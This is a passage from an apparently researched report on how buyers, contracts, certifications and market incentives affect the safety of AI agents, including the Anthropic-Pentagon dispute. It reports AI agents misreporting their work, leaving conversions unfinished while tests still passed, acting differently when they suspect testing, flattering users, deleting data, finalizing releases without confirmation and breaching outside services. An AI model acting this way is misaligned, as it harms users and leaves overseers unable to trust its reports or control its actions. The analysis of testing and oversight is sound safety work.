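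Anthropic published this story to promote auto mode, and presumably chose customers who were happy with it. The prototype is still good evidence that at least one company wanted automated review before Anthropic offered it. It doesn't show that companies like Nuro caused Anthropic to build auto mode, since Anthropic also knew that individual users approved nearly every prompt. Company buyers had a clearer effect on the timing of the new default, which reached them later.

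Security and legal staff are held responsible for a breach and get little credit for hours saved, unlike the programmers who skip permission prompts. A company can therefore insist on safeguards that its engineers would have turned off, though it may also refuse tools that are worth the risk.

### The steps of a purchase

Suppose an online retailer with 300 employees wants an agent to handle complaints about double charges. The agent would read customers' emails, look up their orders and issue refunds. Job titles vary, but the purchase might go like this:

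| Step | What the buyer can require | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A list of the agent's tasks, the data it needs and the actions it may take alone | Whoever controls the budget |
| Security questionnaire | Audit reports, test results and an explanation of how the agent gets access | Security staff |
| Trial | Complete activity logs and permission to attack the agent | Security staff and the team that would use it |
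| Contract | Limits on data use, notice of incidents and model changes, a right to test | Legal and privacy staff |
| Administrator settings | The power to disable bypass mode, restrict connectors and forbid actions | The IT administrator |
| Rollout | Searchable logs and a way to stop every agent at once | Security staff and team managers |
| Renewal | Access to the next model in time to test it | Whoever controls the budget |

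The first step determines how useful the others are. If the customer service team asks for "an agent connected to our systems", nobody can say later whether it has too much access. If the team asks for an agent that can refund up to $100, only to the card the customer paid with, security staff can test those limits and an administrator can enforce them.

### What certificates show

Security staff usually begin with a questionnaire, and vendors often answer it by sending certificates. Two of the most common, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001, mainly cover how the vendor runs its business.

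SOC 2 is a report in which an independent accountant examines a vendor's controls, such as who can open customer data and how quickly former employees lose access. It always covers security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or 12 months, so it is much more informative. The buyer should check which products the report covers and read any exceptions the accountant found.

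ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. A certified company must have a process for assigning responsibility, assessing risks, considering effects on people and correcting problems. The auditor certifies this process, not any particular agent.

Suppose, for example, that a vendor's policy requires an engineer to assess the risk of accidental deletions before each release. An auditor selects 25 releases and finds 25 signed assessments, so the process is working as designed. The agent could still delete the wrong files if the engineers' assessments were poor. Testing for that means giving the agent an ambiguous request, such as "delete the old environments", and seeing what it deletes.

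AIUC-1, a newer certification scheme from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines an audit of the applicant's controls with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* describes it as the first certification standard built specifically to test how agents behave. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

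Certification starts when the vendor and an accredited auditor agree on which product to assess, according to Sensiba, a firm that performs these audits. A certificate for a vendor's chatbot therefore shows little about the same vendor's refund agent. The buyer should ask for the test results, including which version of the agent the testers used, what tools it had and how many attacks succeeded.

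arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the scheme is a commercial initiative driven by one small company. Established auditors have joined it, though. The British standards body BSI performs the audit of operational controls, as BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* explains. But BSI and Sensiba both earn money from certification, and neither gives evidence that certified agents cause fewer incidents.

| Scheme | What it examines | Evidence that the agent behaves safely |
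|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether the vendor's controls worked over several months | Little, unless a control directly limits the agent |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the vendor has a working process for managing AI risks | None directly |
| AIUC-1 | The vendor's controls and the agent's response to attacks | Some, for the version and setup tested |

Evidence about a vendor's management processes is still useful because test results go out of date. PowerToFly reports that AIUC-1 updates its requirements every quarter. A vendor that released a new model every five hours, as Cursor can, could release more than 400 versions between updates. The buyer would be relying on the vendor's own process to catch problems in every version except the one tested.

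### What a trial can and can't detect

A trial lets the buyer see how the agent behaves in the buyer's own setting. The retailer could give the agent 300 old complaints and compare its refunds with the employees' decisions. If the agent makes no serious mistakes, the true rate is probably below 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At 100 complaints a day, a rate just under 1% would mean about one serious mistake a day. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 complaints with no serious mistakes.

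Including difficult cases on purpose is more efficient. The retailer could hide instructions in some of the emails, have a customer ask about somebody else's order, and make the payment system fail halfway through a refund. It should also compare the agent's reports with the activity log.

The trial should give the agent the same permissions and amount of data as the live system, but the data should be a copy that the agent can safely damage. Yue's small test inbox never triggered the problem that led the agent to delete her real emails. It is also better not to tell the agent that it is in a trial, since some recent models appear to behave better when they think they are being tested.

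### Contract terms and the federal clause

A retailer with 300 employees probably can't rewrite a large vendor's contract, but the US government can. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for many federal agencies, wrote an AI contract clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause covers both chatbots and AI agents if the government is buying them and they process government data. The clause generally doesn't apply to AI that contractors use only internally.

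GSA adopted the clause as a temporary departure from its usual regulations, before formal rulemaking. It had received more than 75 comments over the summer and made several of the changes companies wanted, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A private buyer could adapt some of its terms:

| Federal term | What the retailer could ask for |
|---|---|
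| Notice within 72 hours of a serious violation of the clause | The same notice if the agent or vendor exposes customers' data |
| Notice within seven days of a change that significantly weakens safeguards or performance | Notice before the change takes effect |
| The government may run automated tests for safety, truthfulness and bias | Permission to run its own tests, including simulated attacks |
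| The government may suspend use at any time | The right to stop the agent without paying for the rest of the contract |
| The contractor must provide guidance when compliance depends on the setup | A list of the settings the vendor considers safe |

Seven days may be too long to wait for notice about an agent that can spend money. At 100 complaints a day, the retailer's agent could handle 700 with weaker safeguards before anyone told the retailer. The retailer should also ask for limits on how the vendor uses the retailer's data. PubKGroup reported that GSA's June draft barred vendors from using government data to train models.

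Other federal rules mostly concern what a model writes. In December 2025, the White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) required agencies to put two principles into new contracts for language models. The Department of Energy (2026) lists these as truth-seeking and ideological neutrality in guidance for its purchasing staff. An agent that meets both principles could still take a harmful action, such as deleting a database. GSA's clause is more relevant to agents because it requires vendors to give notice when they loosen "behavioral constraints", but most of its terms protect data.

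### Settings, rollout and renewal

Administrator settings can be more dependable than contract terms. A contract may entitle the retailer to compensation after an agent sends out customer records, but a setting can stop the agent from sending them. The retailer can require certain settings as a condition of purchase and check during the trial that they work. For example, an ordinary employee could try to turn on bypass mode after the administrator has disabled it.

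In Claude Code, an administrator's rules for auto mode can block an action even when an employee asks for it. The companies in Vorwerck's account added their own limits. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. Gusto sends its connectors' traffic through a separate system that inspects prompts and restricts tools. A buyer can add a system like Gusto's without waiting for the vendor to change its product.

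Some of these limits protect other people too. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails, and Zhou made a similar change at Nuro. At Gusto, Chad Kunsman switches out of auto mode when working on live systems and checks each tool call by hand. Individual engineers chose these limits, so a company that depends on these limits should make them policy.

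During rollout, the company needs to see what its agents are doing. At Garner, every employee has Claude Code, connected to customer records and the data warehouse. Magnussen said that letting everyone build their own workflows without usage data "would be very dangerous". The retailer could start with one team and read a sample of logs each week. It should keep its own copies of the logs for at least a year, because a leak may be discovered long after the session.

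A buyer's threat to leave at renewal is weak if the buyer has no time to test the alternative. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends borrowing GSA's combination of notice, access to the next model and tests run by the buyer. Notice alone doesn't help much. If the retailer's tests take three weeks and the vendor provides the new model two weeks before withdrawing the old one, the retailer has to switch before it has finished testing.

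### Why these requirements can fail

Employees can avoid the process by using a tool the company never approved. The Vercel breach began this way, and the Salesforce survey linked disconnected agents to more unauthorized use. Refusing employees' requests can therefore backfire.

Suppose 100 employees want an agent, and each person using an unapproved agent adds ten units of risk, compared with one unit for an approved agent. If the company approves an agent, 90 people use it and ten use unapproved ones, for a total of 90 + 100 = 190 units. If the company refuses, 60 people go without and 40 use unapproved agents, for a total of 400. Refusing is safer only if it leaves fewer than 19 people using unapproved agents. Blocking unapproved applications from company accounts would help in either case.

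Questionnaires are another weak point because vendors can't verify many of the promises they make in their answers. The law firm Baker Botts described a 200-person company selling a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under GSA's March draft, the company would have had to certify that its AI supplier complied with every provision, although its only agreement with that supplier was a standard online contract it couldn't negotiate. The final clause calls for "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors but still relies partly on the subcontractors' written assurances.

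A vendor can answer a buyer's question honestly and still be wrong. If a buyer had asked Microsoft whether Copilot's code tool could reach the network, Microsoft's honest answer would have been wrong. A buyer should therefore ask how the vendor tested each important control, then repeat a few of the tests itself.

Companies also tend to negotiate protection for themselves rather than for people outside the deal, such as Vercel's customers. GSA's clause applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued over the summer that obligations "should follow the data", which makes sense for preventing leaks. But an agent can harm people without leaking anything, for example by wrongly stopping someone's benefit payments. The government's right to test for bias and truthfulness may protect the public indirectly, but the vendor's duty to report problems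 is to the government.

Finally, executives may want to deploy an agent before the safeguards are ready. The EY survey found a gap between agents' authority and companies' ability to monitor them. This is consistent with executives rushing deployment, but the survey doesn't show who pushed for speed or whether security staff objected. A sensible precaution is to require an executive who overrules the security team to record the reason and accept responsibility for the risk.

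### A buyer that wanted fewer limits

Powerful buyers can also press a vendor to remove safeguards. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, but Anthropic refused.

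In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. These measures went much further than declining to buy the product. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

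Spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or deploying autonomous weapons, but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes". He also said that Anthropic's limits could jeopardize critical operations and put troops at risk (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, saying that the military can't plan around a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical tool.

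Anthropic replied that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Its chief executive pointed out in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, that the military already used Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis. The two sides therefore disagreed about those two uses, not about whether Anthropic should work with the military.

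Both sides' arguments were partly about safety. A model could get soldiers killed by refusing an order mid-operation, or kill civilians by picking the wrong target. The people under surveillance or near the target aren't parties to the contract, so Anthropic's limits gave them some protection that the buyer had no commercial reason to request. If the Pentagon didn't want either use, accepting the limits might have restricted it little at the time. But it would still have had to trust Anthropic's interpretation of them, and its plans could change.

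Courts have ruled differently on two versions of the designation, made under different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them, finding it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and not a response to a credible threat, as Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports. She also blocked Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic.

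On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* describes two of the judges also worrying, at the hearing in May, that the model was unpredictable. That worry applies to any vendor's model, including one sold without limits on its use. The ruling concerned Hegseth's authority to exclude Claude and did not settle whether military AI is safer without Anthropic's limits.

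On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice the law required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

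GSA's March draft would have given the government similar freedom, letting it use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and overriding vendors' safety policies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft scaled back that license. The final clause still takes precedence over any vendor policy that conflicts with it.

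A private buyer may share the Pentagon's concern about losing an important tool without warning. It can address much of that concern by asking for a precise list of prohibited uses, notice before the vendor cuts off access, and time to switch products. None of these requires the vendor to drop limits that protect other people.

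## Counting how often product incentives work against safety

Product incentives can work for or against safety. Nuro's security staff wanted more checks than its programmers did, while ChatGPT's users gave a thumbs up to flattery. The share that works against safety depends on what one counts, so no single percentage can describe it.

### Why the denominator matters

How often product incentives work against safety depends on what is counted. In Claude Code, the wish for fewer interruptions is one preference, which may be counted as unsafe. But it involves two product decisions, because bypass mode removes the check and auto mode replaces it. Counting sessions gives 25%, the share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode. Counting expected harm also requires knowing how dangerous those sessions were. If each was ten times as dangerous as any other session, they caused about 77%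 of the harm.

Published cases also distort the count, because people are more likely to write about an agent that deleted an inbox than one that left it intact. Suppose 20 of every 100 product decisions work against safety, and people publish accounts of half of those but only 5% of the rest. Readers would see ten bad cases and four good ones, and might conclude that 71% of decisions work against safety. Other biases make the share look smaller, since vendors publicize safeguards that customers liked and unnoticed harm goes unreported.

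### Coding ten examples

A tally can still show where the conflicts are, provided the coding rules are explicit. Each example in the table pairs a customer preference with a product feature or decision that serves it. The coding has two steps:

1. Compare the feature with what the customer would probably use instead. If it lowers expected harm, the pair favors safety.
2. Otherwise, apply the four-question test to the failure that the feature makes more likely. Four yeses mean that customers will punish the failure, so the pair favors safety. A clear no means that the pair opposes safety. If there is no clear no but some answers depend on the customer or the case, the pair is mixed.

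| Preference and product | Failure | Sees it, in time, bears loss, judges odds | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fixes, from an agent that edits at once | A visible bug remains | Yes, yes, yes, yes | Favors |
| A say in the approach, through plan approval | The agent pursues the wrong goal | Not needed | Favors |
| Limits on employees' agents, through administrator settings | Leaked company data | Not needed | Favors |
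| Fewer interruptions, through automated review | Deleted data | Not needed | Favors |
| Fewer interruptions, through bypass mode outside a sandbox | Deleted data | Yes, depends, depends, depends | Mixed |
| Confident reports, from an agent that summarizes its own work | A false claim of success | Depends, depends, yes, depends | Mixed |
| An agent that can use everything, through connectors with full permissions | Stolen data | No, no, depends, no | Opposes |
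| Passing tests, from an agent rewarded for passing them | A hidden bug | No, no, depends, unclear | Opposes |
| Agreement, from a model trained on thumbs-up clicks | Harmful flattery | No, no, depends, no | Opposes |
| Code that users keep, from an agent trained on persistence | A security flaw | No, no, depends, unclear | Opposes |

The tally is four in favor, two mixed and four opposed. Reasonable people could code several rows differently, especially automated review and confident reports.

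Automated review counts as favoring safety because Anthropic's testers missed almost eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did. Auto mode would therefore make people like those testers less safe only if it led their agents to attempt almost eight times as many. The likely alternative to auto mode was also becoming less safe. Anthropic reports that the share of users with rules letting shell commands run without a prompt was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. But auto mode did much worse on ambiguous requests, and someone who reads every prompt carefully may be safer without it. For a company made up of such people, "mixed" is the better code for this row.

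The row for confident reports is coded as mixed because customers hate the false reports they catch, so the incentive depends on how many they catch. A user will probably catch a false claim about a broken button, but may never learn that the agent skipped a file. Anyone who thinks most false claims are hard to catch, like the skipped file, would code the row as opposing safety.

### Weighting by severity

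The simple tally gives the same weight to a broken button and a stolen customer database. One alternative is to give each pair 1 point if the failure mostly wastes time, 10 if it leaves a hidden defect that someone can still fix, and 100 if it can destroy data, leak it or seriously hurt a person.

Bug fixes and plan approval then get 1 point each. False reports, test shortcuts and security flaws get 10 each, and the other five pairs get 100. Flattery is in the 100-point group because OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT destabilized some users, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. One of the first signs was a wave of emails to Sam Altman and other executives from people who praised the chatbot for understanding them as no person ever had.

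| Method | Favors | Mixed | Opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair counts once | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| The same, with both contested rows recoded | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Weighted by severity | 38% | 21% | 41% |
| Weighted, with both contested rows recoded | 19% | 38% | 43% |

Weighting barely changes the initial totals, but five pairs now carry 94% of the weight, so the percentages depend mostly on judgments about a few severe cases. Recoding only automated review cuts the "favors" share from 38% to 19%. Giving flattery 10 points instead of 100 cuts the "opposes" share from 41% to 29%.

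These weights also don't account for how often each failure happens. Tang and colleagues provide some evidence on this for coding by classifying the damage in the 16,118 breakdowns they found. About 14,590 only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, 1,361 did easily reversible damage to a system, and 11 did damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent had crossed a clear limit on its authority, for example by finalizing a release without confirmation or deleting work that the developer hadn't saved to the project's history.

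Suppose the three kinds cost $10, $100 and $10,000 each. The 11 worst cases, 0.07% of the total, would then account for 28% of the cost. If those cases cost $100,000 each, they would account for 80%. Both figures are uncertain, because the model that labeled severity matched the experts only 64% of the time, and a few wrong labels among 11 cases would change the result a lot. But they show why a vendor that tries to reduce the number of complaints could succeed without reducing harm much.

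### What people would pay for

If customers would pay more for a safer agent, vendors would have a reason to build one even where failures are hard to see. There is little direct evidence on whether customers would.

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, gave 1,999 American users of AI assistants six choices between hypothetical subscription plans. The plans varied in price and in how the company handled conversations. From the choices, Zou estimated what each protection was worth:

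| Protection | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No person reviews the conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 |

Keeping people out of their conversations was worth $9.45 to users for tasks that weren't sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. But these purchases were hypothetical, and although more than 80% of users said they were concerned about how companies use their data, only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

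Privacy and safety can also conflict. A vendor often has to read a sample of sessions to find out what its agents are doing wrong, but these users would pay the most to avoid human review. A vendor that sold them an exemption from review could lose one of its better ways of finding failures that customers miss.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about handing over tasks such as booking travel or managing money. People who expected to save money wanted more automation. Privacy concerns made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for other factors. Many participants said in their own words that they wanted an agent to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final say. The researchers asked what participants would pay for automation, so the survey doesn't show whether they would pay extra for that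 control.

A vendor could test whether customers will pay for a safer agent by offering two versions of the same agent, one of which costs $5 more a month and keeps deleted files for 30 days. It could tell half of the customers how often the agent deletes something important. If only the informed half paid for the safer version, the obstacle would be ignorance of the risk. If neither half did, the vendor would need a reason other than customer demand to offer it.

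### Whether customers leave after a failure

The best recent test of whether publicized failures drive customers away came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said it hadn't intended this, and found that the agents had also breached four other services.

It is unclear whether it did. The payments company Ramp tracks which AI companies its business customers pay. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI on this measure in April, with 34.4% of businesses to OpenAI's 32.3%. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, which covers a period before the breach became public, shows that the lead had grown from 2.1 points to 2.9. Because the lead was already growing, a wider lead afterward wouldn't show that the breach caused the increase.

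Spending is also hard to interpret. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, from September, describes falling AI spending among Ramp's customers, but the effective price of using the models had dropped 41% since March, and many engineers take time off in August. A business could have used OpenAI's models as much as before and still paid much less.

Separating these effects would take data on whether individual companies that had read about the breach, or had more to lose from one like it, switched more often than others. Even then, low switching might mean that customers thought every vendor had the same problem. Forlini (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that Anthropic searched its records after the breach and found three unrelated cases of its AI doing the same thing.

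### When companies give something up

Companies sometimes accept a loss for safety, but usually after something has gone wrong. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, which its test users had preferred, after the public complained. After the Hugging Face breach, it used 3 million hours of AI chip time to investigate. Experts who spoke to Forlini valued that at between $4 million and $15 million, although OpenAI may have taken it from its existing research budget. An OpenAI engineer also said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had a financial interest in regaining trust.

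Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use is a clearer example, because it came before any such failure and, by the company's account, cost billions of dollars in business. The Pentagon disputes that the limits made anyone safer. Anthropic also kept its restriction on requests about cutting-edge AI development despite users' fury, though it agreed to make the restriction visible. On a smaller scale, it stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the extra processing that auto mode needs, which removed one reason to turn the safeguard off.

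None of these cases shows how often companies face such a choice and decide the other way. When a product team quietly drops a safeguard because it would reduce usage by 1%, there is no public record of the decision.

### Greenblatt's argument about commercial pressure

Ryan Greenblatt has predicted which failures the market will fix. In an April 2026 post for Redwood Research, he described how Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversold their work, stopped early and played down problems. When he asked an agent to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks, it wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed, and the agent presented the unfinished conversion as keeping the old code for compatibility.

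Greenblatt expects companies to fix much of this, because it wastes customers' time and slows the companies' own research. He is less confident about work that is hard to check, such as research that experts disagree about or that takes about as long to check as to do. Companies could satisfy most customers by collecting better training data for tasks that are easy to grade, or by making agents extremely good at a few measurable goals, but neither would do much for hard-to-check work. Better ways for people to supervise AI would help with some of it. Training methods that made good behavior carry over to every kind of task could mostly solve the problem, provided the models weren't secretly working against their developers.

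He gave about a 70% chance that the behavior he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts are about tasks as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones, so even if a future agent honestly did everything he asked of Opus 4.6, that would not settle whether the forecasts were right. He also thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on work that is very hard to check.

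The year doesn't end until April 2027, and the evidence so far is mixed. Newer models cheat less on coding tests, though perhaps partly because they suspect they are being tested. False reports have been harder to eliminate. Claude Fable 5, released two months after the post, misled the user in 40% of OverclaimBench's file reviews, although a short script can detect skipped files. The failure may persist because few customers run such a script, which suggests that the market responds to the failures customers notice rather than to all the failures they could detect.

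Real sessions up to April 2026 fit the same pattern. As breakdowns became rarer, the share involving ignored instructions and false reports grew, while the share involving faulty code and wrong diagnoses shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than honesty or obedience because working code is easier to measure. But nearly all the sessions came before Greenblatt's forecast.

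A commenter on the Redwood Research post agreed that the problem was real and more common than they had thought, but found it less frightening than the strategic deception many researchers had expected. The commenter argued that bad habits are easier to detect and mainly make agents less useful. If so, customers have good reason to demand a fix. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, but said he had expected companies not to release models that obviously cheat, because he thought the problem would be easy to train away. Companies released such models even though they already had the same commercial reasons to fix the problem.

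### The case that reliability sells

People who sell agents to businesses are more optimistic. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying "businesses value trust and reliability". Amodei describes "synergies" between safety research and building products that companies want. A bank that worries about prompt injection or invented facts pays for progress on problems that safety researchers also study. He adds that companies selling to businesses have less reason to make their products addictive than companies that sell consumers' attention to advertisers.

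Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, says many customers choose Claude because they trust it to do what they asked. A Salesforce executive offered some outside support for this, telling Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed the company to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure.

If making an agent reliable for a bank also makes it honest about a research project, market incentives could fix much more than the failures banks notice. Greenblatt accepts that this could happen if the training generalizes well enough. The disagreement is partly about how training works, so sales figures alone can't resolve it.

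The sales figures are ambiguous. Kahn attributes Claude's success largely to its performance on tasks such as coding, and reports that cheaper rivals could become a threat as the performance gap narrows. Figma chose Claude for the quality of its code, and Microsoft chose it for its handling of spreadsheets. Amodei has acknowledged that it is difficult to balance safety with commercial pressure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026).

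Jensen's argument is convincing for work that a customer can check. She says the test is whether the model did what the customer asked. A customer can answer that about a spreadsheet but may have only the agent's word about a security audit of 40 files.

### Changes that would move a case

A vendor or buyer can change some of the answers in the table. Faster detection helps most with test shortcuts. If a company runs hidden tests before paying for the work, it sees the false fix in time to reject it, and an agent that solves the real problem starts to look better than one that doesn't.

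Software that automatically lists the files the agent never opened and the tests it never ran would help customers catch more false claims of success before they rate the work. Honest reports may then start to get better ratings.

Making actions reversible limits the damage from carelessness without making users more careful. If deleted files go to a holding folder, the user loses only the minutes it takes to restore them. That would make bypass mode safer for cleanup tasks, but not for payments, emails or leaked passwords.

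For connectors, the most useful change is to make whoever chose the risk pay for the losses. In the earlier example of reviewing a single action, a user with the testers' catch rate had no selfish reason to review. The user gains one once they have to cover about 21% of other people's loss, or $4,200. Few employees could pay that, but a company could charge it to the department that asked for the access, and a contract could require a vendor to share it.

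Flattery is the hardest failure to correct, because detecting it faster doesn't help when customers enjoy it. Even ratings collected later would miss the harm to other people, so the vendor would have to measure flattery directly and be willing to release the version that users rate lower.
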